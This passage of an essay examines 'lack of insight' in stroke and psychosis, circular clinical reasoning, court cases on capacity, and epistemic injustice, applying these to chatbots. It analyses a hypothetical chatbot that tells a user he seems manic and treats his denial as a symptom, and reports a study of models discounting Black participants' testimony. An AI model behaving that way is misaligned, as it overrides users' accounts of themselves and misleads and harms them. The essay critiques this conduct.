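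The effect of the water soon wears off. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) covers nine studies of treatments, most of them with only a few patients. In the most striking result, a woman who watched a video of herself trying to move became aware of her paralysis at once and remained aware of it. Another patient improved dramatically with video but later relapsed. According to Gainotti, the patient found what he had learned so distressing that he tried to avoid further sessions, which is some support for the idea that denial protects people.

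### From paralysis to psychosis

People with psychosis lose touch with reality to some degree, for example by hearing voices or holding delusions, and many of them say they aren't ill. In 1991 the psychologist Xavier Amador and colleagues argued in *Awareness of Illness in Schizophrenia* that this unawareness often resembles anosognosia after a stroke. Amador later set out three signs of it in *I Am Not Sick, I Don't Need Help!*, a book for families: the unawareness is severe and lasts for months or years, it doesn't change despite overwhelming evidence, and the person explains that evidence away illogically.

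DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's current diagnostic manual, largely adopts this view. It describes unawareness of illness as typically a symptom of schizophrenia rather than a way of coping, and compares it to anosognosia after brain damage. But Rivest (2022) notes in *When Lay Knowledge is a Symptom* that insight, which in psychiatry means a patient's recognition that they are ill and need treatment, isn't among the diagnostic criteria. Under the written criteria, at least, a psychiatrist can't diagnose schizophrenia on the grounds that the patient disagrees.

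The evidence for a neurological cause is weaker than the comparison suggests. If poor insight came from a brain deficit like the one in stroke, patients with poor insight should do worse on tests of thinking. They do, but only slightly. In 2006 André Aleman and colleagues combined 35 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of about 0.17 between insight and cognitive performance. Squaring this gives 0.03, so differences in test performance account for about 3 percent of the differences in insight. Brain-imaging studies have linked poor insight to differences in several regions, often in the frontal lobes, but they disagree about which. (Disagreement of that sort isn't fatal, since the location of the damage varies in stroke too.)

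Brain scans can help explain why somebody is unaware of an illness only if separate evidence shows that they have it. Pacella and colleagues had that evidence because they had tested the strength of every patient's arm. Without such evidence, even a much stronger correlation between brain scans and whether people accept a diagnosis wouldn't show which people were right.

Amador's signs have the strength of referring to evidence besides the denial. But they are harder to apply than they look, because the clinician and the patient may disagree about what that evidence shows. A laboratory can test a man's water if he says his neighbours are poisoning it, but no laboratory test can settle whether a voice he agrees nobody else hears is his dead brother's.

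Amador doesn't recommend arguing in either case. He advises families to listen, empathise, agree where they can and build a partnership, and to avoid the word "schizophrenia" if it only causes arguments. He is the best-known defender of the idea that denial can be a symptom, yet he recommends a much gentler response to it than the chatbot gave the man with the roundabouts.

### What a judgment of poor insight measures

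Clinicians mean several things by insight. The definitions Rivest reviews include awareness of having a disorder, of particular symptoms, of their social consequences and of the need for treatment, and the ability to attribute the symptoms to the disorder. A patient could have some of these without the others. A woman who knows that her voices aren't real but refuses a drug because it made her gain twenty kilos has good insight into her symptoms, and perhaps good judgment about the drug. A clinician who counts willingness to take medication as part of insight would still give her a lower score.

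People may also reject a diagnosis because they fear losing a job or custody of a child, or because they explain the experience by grief, trauma or religion. Laura Guidry-Grimes, a philosopher and bioethicist, argued in *Ethical complexities in assessing patients' insight* (2019) that clinicians work with competing ideas of insight, and that a finding of poor insight affects how much they trust the patient as a source of knowledge.

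Rivest spent four months following social workers on a psychiatric ward in a Canadian general hospital, and interviewed three of them, along with two managers and ten former patients. One social worker, whom she calls Natalie, said that patients with good insight "will say yes to everything because they realize they need help". If staff recognise insight by whether a patient says yes, a patient who understands his illness but wants a different treatment can't show them that he understands it.

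A patient called Stephanie was in almost this position. She understood why she was in hospital but refused treatment, and for a time she refused to eat, wash or speak. Rivest reports that staff saw such patients as having less insight because they resisted. Staff also told her that some psychiatrists lowered the doses of patients who persistently refused, so that those patients couldn't argue their case effectively at a hearing. Rivest didn't witness this, but if it happened, the psychiatrists were tampering with the evidence the hearing would consider.

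Rivest's evidence comes from one ward, and she didn't set out to study insight. Staff chose who could attend the group where she recruited patients, and the patients she interviewed were mostly positive about their stay. She also sometimes overinterprets remarks. For example, she cites another social worker as treating the refusal of hospital as a symptom, but in the remark she quotes, the social worker says only that families feel powerless while a patient is still very ill. Natalie's comment supports Rivest's argument much better.

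One good reply from clinicians is that poor insight predicts what happens to patients, including whether they keep taking treatment. But somebody who disagrees with a treatment is likely to stop it whether the disagreement is a symptom or a considered opinion. Gurbai, Fitton and Martin (2020), in *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, summarise a stronger version from Scott and Prowacki, who cite evidence that insight is associated with outcomes directly, and not only through patients stopping their treatment. If so, insight scores probably measure more than obedience, although the severity of the illness might affect both insight and outcomes.

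Some patients also come to agree with their doctors. Denise, one of Rivest's interviewees, fought her admission but decided after about twelve hours that she did need help. She said so after she had left the hospital, when she had little to gain by it. Agreement on the ward is weaker evidence, because patients there earned privileges and discharge by accepting treatment and joining activities.

### The circularity argument

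The critics' main charge is that judgments about insight are circular. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. A clinician infers that a patient is ill partly from what the patient says.
2. The patient disagrees, and the clinician records this as lack of insight.
3. Lack of insight is common in the illness, so the clinician counts it as further evidence that the patient is ill.
4. The patient's disagreement has therefore made the clinician more confident that the patient is ill.

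If the clinician would also have taken agreement as confirmation, the judgment is self-sealing.

The mistake is easy to miss because the wording changes at the second step. The clinician hears the patient deny being ill, then calls the denial a lack of insight. That term means that the patient is ill and doesn't know it, so using it assumes what the clinician is trying to find out. A patient can lack insight into an illness only if he has it, just as he can be unaware of a paralysis only if he is paralyzed.

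Suppose a psychiatrist is 60 percent confident that a patient has schizophrenia, and the patient denies being ill. In 1994 Amador and colleagues judged nearly 60 percent of their patients with schizophrenia to be moderately or severely unaware of having a mental disorder. If 60 percent of people with the illness deny it, and practically everyone without it does, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 and should lower the psychiatrist's confidence from 60 to 47 percent. Counting the denial as evidence of schizophrenia is therefore a mistake, and it can get worse when another clinician reads the notes.

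Instead she writes "lacks insight", and a colleague reads it. He might think the phrase is, say, five times as common in the notes of people with schizophrenia as in other people's notes. That could be true, because psychiatrists seldom write it about people they think are well. If he also starts out 60 percent confident in the diagnosis, he ends up 88 percent confident. But the phrase is informative only because it records the first psychiatrist's opinion. If his 60 percent already reflected her opinion, he has counted it twice, and he has treated a denial that should have made him less confident as support for the diagnosis.

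Defenders of insight scales can fairly answer that clinicians are meant to use them only after making a diagnosis. Amador's own scale requires the interviewer to establish that a symptom is present before rating the patient's awareness of it. This use isn't circular, because the clinician doesn't rely on the patient's denial to reach the diagnosis. The argument applies when clinicians count a lack of insight towards the diagnosis, or when they doubt the diagnosis and the patient's disagreement convinces them of it.

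### Evidence from outside the circle

A clinician can avoid this circular reasoning by using evidence that doesn't depend on the patient's disagreement. A simple check is to cross the denial out of the notes and ask whether the remaining evidence would support the judgment.

There is often evidence of illness that doesn't depend on whether the patient agrees with staff. A sister may report that the patient has slept two hours a night for a week, or a bank statement may show that he has spent his savings on eleven bicycles. Rivest describes a Mrs. Latour, whom staff considered to have very little insight, and who introduced herself as both a medical professional and an attorney. A call to the professional registers could settle both claims. If both were false and she believed them, the staff had good evidence of a delusion, and would have had it even if she had agreed to everything they proposed.

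The evidence must also meet Popper's demand that it could have turned out the other way. A call to the medical registers passes this test because it could show that a patient who claims to be a doctor is one. A relative's account passes if the clinician asks an open question before mentioning a diagnosis. The account is weaker evidence if the relative is in a dispute with the patient over money or is repeating a leaflet on schizophrenia.

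Outside evidence usually settles facts rather than their interpretation. Bank records can prove that the man bought the bicycles, but not that he was manic, since he may be opening a shop. The records contradict him if he denies the purchase. But if he says "I bought them, but I'm not ill", he and the doctor agree about the facts, and his reason for buying them deserves consideration.

### Lack of insight in court

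In England and Wales, the Court of Protection makes decisions for adults who can't make their own. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The Act doesn't mention insight, but the court often hears evidence about it.

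Gurbai and colleagues searched all 412 of the court's judgments in a public database from 2007 to 2018 and found 53 (13 percent) in which someone discussed a person's insight into their condition, risks or needs. The share is higher where capacity is in real dispute. Paula Case, in *Dangerous Liaisons?* (2016), looked at 57 health and welfare judgments that discussed capacity in detail and found that about a third mentioned lack of insight. Gurbai and colleagues found no judgment that defined "insight" or used an insight scale. They identified five meanings from how witnesses and judges used the word, each of which could be tested with different evidence.

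| "Lacks insight" meant that the person | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Doesn't accept having a mental health problem | Whether particular beliefs are false |
| Doesn't understand the problem | Medical records, for instance of damage from drinking |
| Doesn't recognise risks | What has happened to them before |
| Doesn't recognise a need for care | How they managed when they lived alone |
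| Doesn't see the value of treatment | What happened when they stopped it |

In one case, a woman called GW told a psychiatrist that she never walked in the road and that her road sense was excellent. He concluded that she was "quite insightless" about road safety and that she couldn't decide whether to go out alone. Watching her cross a few roads with an escort would test her road sense much better than asking her about it.

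Some judgments come close to circular reasoning. In the case of SL, who had paranoid schizophrenia, the expert said that her illness caused her lack of insight, that her lack of insight made her refuse to accept information about her condition, and that she therefore couldn't use or weigh it. Her refusal is both the evidence for her lack of insight and what that lack is supposed to explain. But the case against her was stronger than this reasoning suggests, because the information she refused to accept was about self-neglect, weight loss and ulcers, which other people could see.

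In the case of JB, a woman with schizophrenia didn't believe she had it, and doctors wanted to know whether she could decide about the amputation of her leg. The judge found that she could, because not believing she had schizophrenia didn't prevent her from weighing up an operation for a different illness.

In 2018 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance to British clinicians, advised that a person described as lacking insight may still have capacity. A clinician who thinks insight is relevant must record what they mean by it and how it affects the decision. None of the 53 cases fully met this standard, but nearly all predate it. Published judgments may also be unrepresentative, since the court doesn't publish them all.

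A later case went further. CT, a man in his fifties with a childhood brain injury, had lived on the street for long periods and was in hospital. Most of the doctors thought he lacked the capacity to decide where to live and what care to accept, while the social workers thought he had it. In September 2024 a judge sided with the doctors. The judge said CT had to be able to weigh, among other things, the fact that he had mental impairments and that they affected his decisions.

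CT's lawyer objected that, on this reasoning, he "cannot weigh the impact of his mental impairment because of his mental impairment". In *CT (Capacity), Re*, Theis (2025) allowed the appeal. She called the approach circular and warned that it risked making a finding of incapacity inevitable for people with a mental impairment. The legal test does not include insight into the impairment. A court must first ask whether the person can make the decision, and only if he can't should it ask whether an impairment is the reason.

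Theis also held that the first judge hadn't properly taken into account evidence such as CT's own words. The judge had relied on a doctor's evidence that CT had no insight into his increasing frailty. Yet when an assessor asked CT about going back to the street, he replied, "I can't do that. I can't do anything without help." Theis didn't decide whether CT had capacity, and sent that question back. In a checklist for future assessments, she warned against "pathologising disagreements".

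A person's disbelief can still count against them in law. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* links CT's case to a 2024 Court of Appeal ruling that disbelieving medical information doesn't in itself show incapacity. But under the same ruling, a patient who rejects an objectively verifiable medical consensus may be unable to use the information.

Some people who carry out these assessments find this difficult. One of them, commenting on that article, describes people who accept help with everyday tasks but don't remember how anxious they get when left alone, so several attempts to care for them at home have failed. The failed attempts are independent evidence that the assessor can discuss with the person. The assessor writes that the hardest cases are those with no such history, where they can discuss only what might happen.

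### What a chatbot has to go on

A chatbot is usually in that last position. It can't ring the user's sister, see his bank statement or watch him cross a road. Nearly everything it knows about him is what he has typed. But his words can contain evidence that doesn't depend on his disagreement.

If the chatbot disregards the denial from the man with the roundabouts, it has only his writing style, his report of a good night's sleep and his career in road design to go on. It can't check how he slept. It can partly check his career by asking how he would design an entry lane to slow cars down, because someone who has done the job for twenty years will probably answer in great detail. He could still look up the answer, just as Mrs. Latour could have read some law. His job matters because unfounded claims of expertise are common in mania, whereas a road engineer can be expected to have strong opinions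 about roundabouts.

Some systems also record when messages arrive. If someone has written at every hour of the night for four nights, the times are evidence that he isn't sleeping, and they don't depend on his account of himself. They are the closest thing a chatbot has to the limp arm, but they are much weaker evidence, because he may work nights or share the account. The chatbot would have to ask, and an answer such as "I'm a night porter" should lower its confidence.

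If a user says he has stopped sleeping and emptied his savings account, those statements are grounds for concern whether or not he denies being manic. The chatbot can tell him that it is responding to those statements, and he can then correct either one.

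## Epistemic injustice and being disbelieved about one's own mind

A user may feel wronged when a chatbot mistakenly rejects his account of his own mind, as people often do when someone refuses to believe them for no good reason. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described a wrong of this sort, one done to people "in their capacity as a knower". Her idea soon spread to medicine, where some psychiatrists think it does more harm than good. Whether it applies to a chatbot depends on why the chatbot disbelieves the user.

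### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) retells Fricker's example of a white police officer who stops a Black driver and asks whether the car is his. The driver truthfully says it is, and the officer doesn't believe him because he is Black.

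Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make their experience understood, sometimes even to themselves, because the shared concepts for it are missing. Fricker's example is sexual harassment. Women suffered it long before the term existed, and other people called it flirting, as Slack and Barclay (2023) explain in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*. The concept was missing because women had too little social power to shape the common vocabulary.

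Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) stress in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* that, for Fricker, being disbelieved is a testimonial injustice only if the credibility deficit comes from the "ethical poison" of prejudice. Without prejudice, a hearer who doubts a truthful speaker has made an innocent error. For example, a police officer who has just heard that a car with a certain number plate was stolen might doubt anyone driving it, so a truthful driver he disbelieves is unlucky rather than wronged.

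Fricker thinks prejudice resists counter-evidence because the prejudiced person has an emotional stake in it, so prejudice can easily produce self-sealing judgments. She also distinguishes between treating someone as an informant and treating them as a mere source of information. A chatbot that takes "I'm not manic" as a symptom treats the user as a mere source of information, much as a doctor treats a thermometer. It draws a conclusion from the fact that the user said the words, without considering whether they are true.

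### Patients whom doctors don't believe

Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd brought the idea into medicine in 2014, using a scene Carel had watched in a hospital. A doctor was stitching a woman who had just given birth. She said it really hurt, and nobody answered. When she asked about an anaesthetic, the doctor told her there was no need because he had nearly finished. Carel and Kidd concluded that the staff hadn't taken her pain seriously. Nielsen and colleagues reply that numbing the area would have meant at least two more jabs. If the doctor had one stitch left, he may have believed her completely and only failed to explain himself. Carel and Kidd's account doesn't include his reasons, or what the woman thought of his answer.

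Crichton and colleagues argue that psychiatric patients are even more exposed to this injustice than other patients, because the stereotypes about them are stronger and hardly any laboratory tests could back up what they say. As a medical student in Munich, Crichton met a young man on an acute ward who said he was related to the Soviet leader of the time. The consultant took the claim as a delusion of grandeur, and therefore as evidence of psychosis, but it turned out to be true.

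They also describe a trap for patients who do have symptoms. These patients become reluctant to report their symptoms because they learn that doing so can lead to detention. If a patient reports them anyway, the psychiatrist may conclude that the patient is too ill to hold them back. The patient has no good option if the psychiatrist would also have interpreted silence as concealment.

### Rewording what the patient said

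Patients can also suffer this injustice when a clinician invites them to speak. *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine* (Bortolotti, 2025) examines clinicians who ask patients how they feel, then challenge or reword the answer before exploring it. Its two examples come from video recordings of young people in British emergency mental health services, which Clara Bergen and colleagues studied.

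Robert said he felt miserable and suicidal. The practitioner pointed out that his expression varied and he sometimes smiled. After getting Robert to agree that he wouldn't have ended his life that night, the practitioner suggested there had been a miscommunication, and Robert had to repeat that he was suicidal. He left with advice to visit a self-help website and carry on with his university counselling. He later came back twice, once with suicidal thoughts and once after an overdose.

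Gemma, who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, said she felt unable to eat. The practitioner asked whether she was trying to have whatever she fancied. She answered, "It's not letting me." Three months later she had lost much more weight and said she now qualified for a diagnosis of anorexia.

Bortolotti accepts that clinicians can disagree with patients, who may exaggerate or be wrong about their own feelings, but she objects when clinicians disagree before finding out what the patient means. She also thinks they need better grounds to dispute how somebody feels than to dispute other kinds of report. She borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Hookway, in which a lecturer treats a student's objection as a request for clarification and answers without discussing the objection.

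Bortolotti's pattern is the closest match to the chatbot's behavior in the roundabouts example. The man gave reasons for his objection, and the chatbot treated the objection as a symptom without asking about any of them. Robert and Gemma said they were ill and the practitioners played it down, whereas the man said he was well. In all three conversations, though, the listener decided what the words meant before asking. Robert's practitioner at least had some independent evidence in his smile, but it was weak evidence because miserable people also smile.

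Bortolotti chose these two conversations because they had gone badly, and she acknowledges that they can't show how common the pattern is. She also accepts that better listening might not have stopped Robert and Gemma from getting worse.

### The psychiatrists' objection

Three American psychiatrists, Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), argue in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist* that most accusations of this kind are unfounded. They point out that the critics rely on a few cases and have no evidence that these are typical. They add that many of the cases are bad practice that psychiatry's own standards already condemn.

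Kious and colleagues' most important argument is that a diagnosis can be relevant to whether a person should be believed, because some mental illnesses affect what people know. A driver's race, by contrast, has no bearing on whether he knows who owns his car. They discuss a woman with psychosis who feared that her partner was leaving her. Staff took this for a delusion, but it was true. Kious and colleagues think the staff may have made an understandable mistake, since she did have psychosis and the claim seemed unlikely. *Determining the scope of epistemic injustice within psychiatry* (2024) adds that she had just accused her nurses of being sexually involved with her partner.

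Kious and colleagues also argue that a psychiatrist's early doubts can change. If a new patient claimed to be Elon Musk's adult son, they would probably doubt it, but they would ring his relatives, read his records and interview him again. They think doubt is sometimes a duty, as when a depressed patient denies any recent suicide attempt although he has a nearly toxic level of paracetamol in his blood and marks around his neck. They worry that psychiatrists afraid of seeming unjust would act as though they believed him, and that patients would come to expect agreement about diagnosis and treatment.

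The marks on the neck are independent evidence, so they don't justify doubting a patient who has no such marks. The defence of early doubt also depends on the phone calls that follow it. A chatbot can't make those calls, so it may well never revise its first impression.

Nielsen and colleagues found no study that measured how often epistemic injustice occurs in healthcare, and no agreed criterion for recognising it. They warn that claims of epistemic injustice could become unfalsifiable if researchers relied only on patients' complaints. Because the prejudice is supposed to be unintentional, a doctor's denial proves very little. But a critic who took that denial as a sign of prejudice would be making a self-sealing inference about the doctor.

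### Where the two sides part

In *Epistemic justice is both a legitimate and an integral goal of psychiatry*, Radoilska and Foreman (2023) answer that the cases illustrated an argument, so their frequency doesn't matter. They define testimonial injustice as discounting relevant evidence without good reason, so avoiding it could never require a doctor to ignore a blood test. They also reject the choice between a moral wrong and a mere mistake, because people usually commit this injustice without intending to.

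A concept can be sound even if its examples are rare, but critics who claim that the injustice is common need numbers to support that claim. Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists*, point to a large literature in which patients report bad experiences, and argue that existing standards evidently haven't prevented them. They say the aim is to avoid a bias by which "all testimonies become a symptom" of the patient's condition, and deny that anyone wants psychiatrists to take everything at face value.

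The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Neither would simply believe the man with the marks on his neck. In *What does epistemic injustice add?* (2023), Kious, Lewis and Kim accept that ignoring a real physical complaint because the patient has a psychiatric history is wrong and an epistemic injustice, but they think "bad clinical reasoning" is a good enough name for it. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab objects in *What does epistemic justice add to good clinical practice?* that no authoritative manual defines good practice.

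The main disagreement is over whether doctors owe patients extra belief to make up for past disbelief. In a letter he excerpts in *Epistemic Justice and Psychiatric Clinical Practice*, Aftab suggests "believe patients" could work as a corrective norm. Kious and colleagues reject this norm because they think such deference would damage a doctor's reasoning.

A hearer with a known bias can reasonably correct for it without deferring to the speaker, just as someone whose bathroom scales read two kilos light should add two kilos. But if nobody has measured a doctor's bias, the doctor doesn't know how much to correct and could easily overshoot. Measuring this bias in doctors is hard because researchers can't show the same patient to a thousand of them with only the diagnosis changed. Researchers can run almost exactly this test on chatbots.

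### Whether a statistical pattern can stand in for prejudice

*Equity Bias* (2026), an ethical framework for AI design, states that AI systems commit both testimonial and hermeneutical injustice. Fricker's definition does not yet support this claim, because it requires the hearer to have a prejudice with an emotional stake behind it, and nobody has shown that a chatbot has such a stake in a user being ill. A chatbot could still give some groups less credibility than others without feeling anything about them.

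There is now good evidence that this happens. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models with a guessing game. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model must guess which urn the chips are coming from. Another participant draws a chip and reports its colour, and the model decides how reliable that participant is. The researchers varied only how the participant was described.

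Suppose 70 percent of the chips in the first urn and 30 percent in the second are red, and the participant reports the colour correctly 80 percent of the time. A report of "red" should raise the model's confidence in the first urn from 50 to 62 percent. If the model instead sets the participant's reliability at 50 percent, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the model's confidence stays at 50 percent whatever colour the participant names. This is the mild form of self-sealing, which Arnold and colleagues count as declining to assess the person.

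In the configuration with the widest racial gap, the model declined to assess a participant described as Black in 46 percent of sessions and one described as white in 9 percent. For an elementary-school boy, the figures were 77 percent if he was Black and 17 percent if he was white, compared with 13 percent for a participant with no description. Yet when the models assessed Black participants, they trusted them slightly more than white ones. The models often justified declining by saying they weren't taking race into account. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the deficit comes from training meant to prevent prejudice.

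This looks very much like testimonial injustice without the prejudice. The models discounted relevant evidence without good reason, which is all Radoilska and Foreman's definition requires, and they did this much more often for one group.

There is one notable difference. In a version with twelve rounds, five configurations learned after each round whether the participant had told the truth. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants had fallen below 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in four of the five. A prejudice of Fricker's kind should have resisted that evidence. (Telling the models to ignore the description had made matters worse, so the habit yielded to evidence but not to instructions.)

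Conversations about a user's mind have no such rounds. A chatbot that tells a man he seems manic almost never gets feedback on whether he was, so a bias that disappears in the experiment could last indefinitely in real conversations. The experiment was about race and coloured chips, so it can't show that models discount people with a psychiatric history. Researchers could test whether they do by changing the description to "a participant with bipolar disorder".

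### Who is responsible

People can treat someone unjustly by trusting a machine too much, even if the machine itself can't be prejudiced. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, call this a credibility excess, in which people believe the algorithm over the person it discredits. They cite John Symons and Ramón Alvarado's discussion of a prisoner who was wrongly refused parole because of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, even though he gave officials evidence that it was wrong. Symons and Alvarado put much of the blame on the program's secrecy, since it is hard to challenge a score if nobody can see how the program reached it.

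Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, finds hermeneutical injustice in American software that predicts which patients will misuse opioids. According to Kay and colleagues, she objects that the software decides what words such as "addiction" mean for a patient's diagnosis without human involvement. Something similar can happen when a user says "manic" and a chatbot stores the word in a note. The user may have meant only that he was having a busy week, but the system applies its own meaning from then on.

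Slack and Barclay come closest to the chatbot case in their discussion of digital phenotyping, in which software infers a person's mental state from data such as their movements, calls and sleep. It might infer that someone is depressed because he keeps forgetting to charge his phone. Slack and Barclay fear that if he has a psychiatric history and says he isn't depressed, his doctor will take the denial as a symptom and the data as objective.

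In one cited study, software predicted schizophrenia relapses with 89 percent sensitivity and 75 percent specificity. If one patient in ten were about to relapse, only 28 percent of its alarms would be correct. A doctor who trusted the software over a patient who disputed an alarm would therefore usually be wrong.

In that situation, the software makes the inference and a doctor dismisses the objection. In a conversation with a chatbot, the same system does both, so responsibility passes to the people who train it and decide how to use it. A company that couldn't have known about a misreading is much like Fricker's innocent hearer, but it loses that excuse once users have reported the pattern and testing for it would be easy. Kay and colleagues warn that the developers of these systems may fail to correct such misreadings even when shown the evidence. A company can therefore commit this injustice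 through a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot itself can be said to commit it.

### An autistic user who seems manic

In a hypothetical case, an autistic woman who has loved tram timetables since she was six sends a chatbot fifty long messages about them at two in the morning. The chatbot tells her that she seems manic, and she replies, "I'm always like this."

A manic episode is a change from how someone usually is, while an autistic person's interest may stay just as intense for decades. The chatbot has seen only one night of her life, so her reply is the best available evidence for telling the two apart. If the chatbot treats her reply as one more denial, it discards that evidence.

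Outsiders have often misjudged autistic behaviour. *Determining the scope of epistemic injustice within psychiatry* describes therapists who trained autistic people to stop seemingly purposeless repetitive movements, such as hand-waving. Autistic adults report that these movements help them cope, and one said that waving her hands had helped her prevent panic attacks, for instance in a crowded elevator. The article argues that the clearest testimonial injustice in psychiatry is ignoring what people say about what it is like to be them, because nobody else can know it as well. It contrasts this with facts that others can check, such as whether someone is related to a Soviet leader. "I'm always like this" is partly checkable, since the woman's sister could confirm it.

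If the woman didn't know that she was autistic, she might have no better answer than "I just like trams", and might even come to believe that she was manic. *Epistemic Justice and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* gives a similar example of hermeneutical injustice, in which an autistic person who has never heard of neurodiversity can only think of herself as abnormal. The chatbot's training data almost certainly include the idea of neurodiversity, so the chatbot's failure would be in not using it.

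Autism doesn't rule out mania, however. If she says she has slept three hours a night this week and that this is new, a lifelong love of trams doesn't explain it. Slack and Barclay describe the error of attributing too much to a known condition. For example, a wheelchair user sees a doctor about a rash she thinks is an allergic reaction, and the doctor assumes the wheelchair caused it. A chatbot that attributed everything to autism would make the same mistake and miss an illness.

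### A religious user who seems deluded

Crichton and colleagues describe the case of a former nun in her early fifties. Someone working on her house alerted the police, who found smoke damage but no fire damage and contacted mental health services. She explained that she had burned incense for years to drive away evil spirits. Doctors detained her under the Mental Health Act. During a week on the ward she showed no psychotic symptoms and didn't try to light anything. A tribunal decided that her beliefs were compatible with her faith and ended the detention.

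How much a belief says about someone's mental health depends on how common it is among well people like them. Suppose that 2 percent of well people in the general population say they protect their homes from evil spirits, and 20 percent of people with psychosis do. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and would raise a 1 percent suspicion of psychosis to about 9 percent. In a religious community the figures might be 60 and 66 percent. The ratio would then be 1.1, and the suspicion would stay at about 1 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

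A chatbot that knows nothing about a user's community may judge her by figures that don't fit it. Once she has explained that everyone at her church behaves as she does, ignorance no longer excuses the mistake, but the chatbot may still tend to interpret her by the majority's norms. Kay and colleagues call a related failing "generative hermeneutical ignorance". Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which produced group selfies of Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors all smiling at the camera like modern Americans.

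Kious and colleagues also condemn the nun's treatment. They write that skilled clinicians can tell even very unusual religious beliefs from psychosis, and should look for independent signs of illness. A chatbot could ask how other people at her church see what she is doing. The answer could suggest illness or count against it, since religious people can become psychotic too, and fellow believers may be the first to notice a change. As for the smoke, the chatbot can warn her about the risk of fire without deciding whether there are spirits.

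### Gaslighting without intent

Users who feel that a chatbot has talked them out of their own experience sometimes call it gaslighting. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband manipulates his wife into believing she is losing her mind. Gaslighting in this strict sense is deliberate, and a chatbot that mistakes enthusiasm for mania presumably isn't trying to make anyone doubt their sanity. People also use the word more loosely, for persistent dismissal by someone with more power. Kay and colleagues apply it to officials in Flint, Michigan, who repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints about discoloured, foul-smelling water that turned out to contain lead.

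The effect on the person may not depend on the aim. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a literature review, reports an argument by the philosophers Michiel De Proost and Giorgia Pozzi that users who feel unheard may gradually lose confidence in themselves as knowers. This is a prediction, and the nearest evidence concerns human staff. Bergen and colleagues, whose recordings Bortolotti used, found that when staff had undermined patients' experiences, the patients reported feeling more distressed and less hopeful, and were less willing to seek help in another crisis.

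A chatbot that wrongly suggests a user is manic might do less damage than a doctor who does the same, because the user can close the window and the chatbot can't detain anyone. A user who has never had a manic episode will probably just be annoyed. But someone who has had one, and didn't notice it at the time, has good reason to wonder whether the chatbot is right. If it then tells her that manic people typically deny being manic, she may stop trusting her own judgment when nothing is wrong with it.

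## Judgments that change the evidence about themselves

A judgment can also escape refutation when acting on it produces behaviour that seems to confirm it. Suppose the man with the roundabouts is well, and in a good mood until the chatbot tells him he seems manic. He is slightly annoyed and says he isn't manic. The chatbot replies that people in a manic episode typically deny it, and now he is angry. He keeps writing until one in the morning, sending three messages in a row, the last very long, about his twenty years of designing junctions and the stupidity of chatbots.

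DSM-5-TR, the American diagnostic manual, allows the mood in a manic episode to be irritable instead of elated. It also lists talking more than usual, an inflated opinion of oneself and a reduced need for sleep as symptoms. An hour with the chatbot has made the man appear to show all four signs. A psychiatrist would not mistake this for mania, because the manual normally requires the mood to last at least a week. But a classifier that scores only the conversation has no record of his mood outside it.

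To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 60 percent of manic users and 10 percent of well users write irritably when unprovoked. Irritation then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability of mania from 10 to 40 percent. Among users whom a chatbot has called manic and then refused to believe, 90 percent of the manic and 80 percent of the well might write irritably. The ratio is then about 1.1, which raises the probability only from 10 to 11 percent. A chatbot that applies the first ratio to a user it has just provoked will estimate a probability nearly four times too high.

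A calm reply could still lower the chatbot's confidence, so this judgment isn't strictly self-sealing, but the chatbot has made a calm reply much less likely. The mistake is also harder to spot than treating a denial as a symptom. If someone checks for circular reasoning by crossing out the man's denial, his irritation remains and looks like independent evidence. They would have to cross out everything he wrote after the chatbot first called him manic.

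### Goffman's looping

The sociologist Erving Goffman described this pattern in *Asylums* (1961), his study of mental hospitals, prisons, convents and other places where people live under a single authority, cut off from the outside world. In what he called "looping", an institution provokes a defensive response from an inmate and then "takes this very response as the target of its next attack".

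Outside such places, someone who has to obey a humiliating order can at least sulk or mutter, but staff inside may punish the sulking as well. In an example Goffman takes from the writer Kathryn Hulme, a woman in a convent has to beg soup from the others' bowls and drink it. She keeps her face blank because she could have to do it all again if she gave one rebellious look.

In a mental hospital, staff can use a patient's response to his diagnosis as evidence of illness. If he is calm and sensible at a conference about the diagnosis, staff may bring up his apathy during recreation, or a bitter letter that his brother forwarded to the hospital. Most people can be pleasant at work and gloomy at home without anyone comparing the two. A chatbot with memory makes such comparisons easy, since a user's bad-tempered remark one night can affect how it answers his tax question a week later.

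People may also show or hide symptoms to suit their audience. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), Goffman mentions patients who feigned bizarre symptoms so that they wouldn't disappoint student nurses by seeming sane. He also quotes the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan, who thought some patients got out of hospital because they had learned to hide their symptoms. In *Asylums*, Goffman suggests that a new patient may be "manic" to avoid conversations that would expose what he has become in other people's eyes.

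Goffman illustrates his argument with memoirs, novels and observations from a hospital, and he doesn't count cases. His book is therefore good evidence of how looping works, but not of how often it happens.

### Hacking's looping effects

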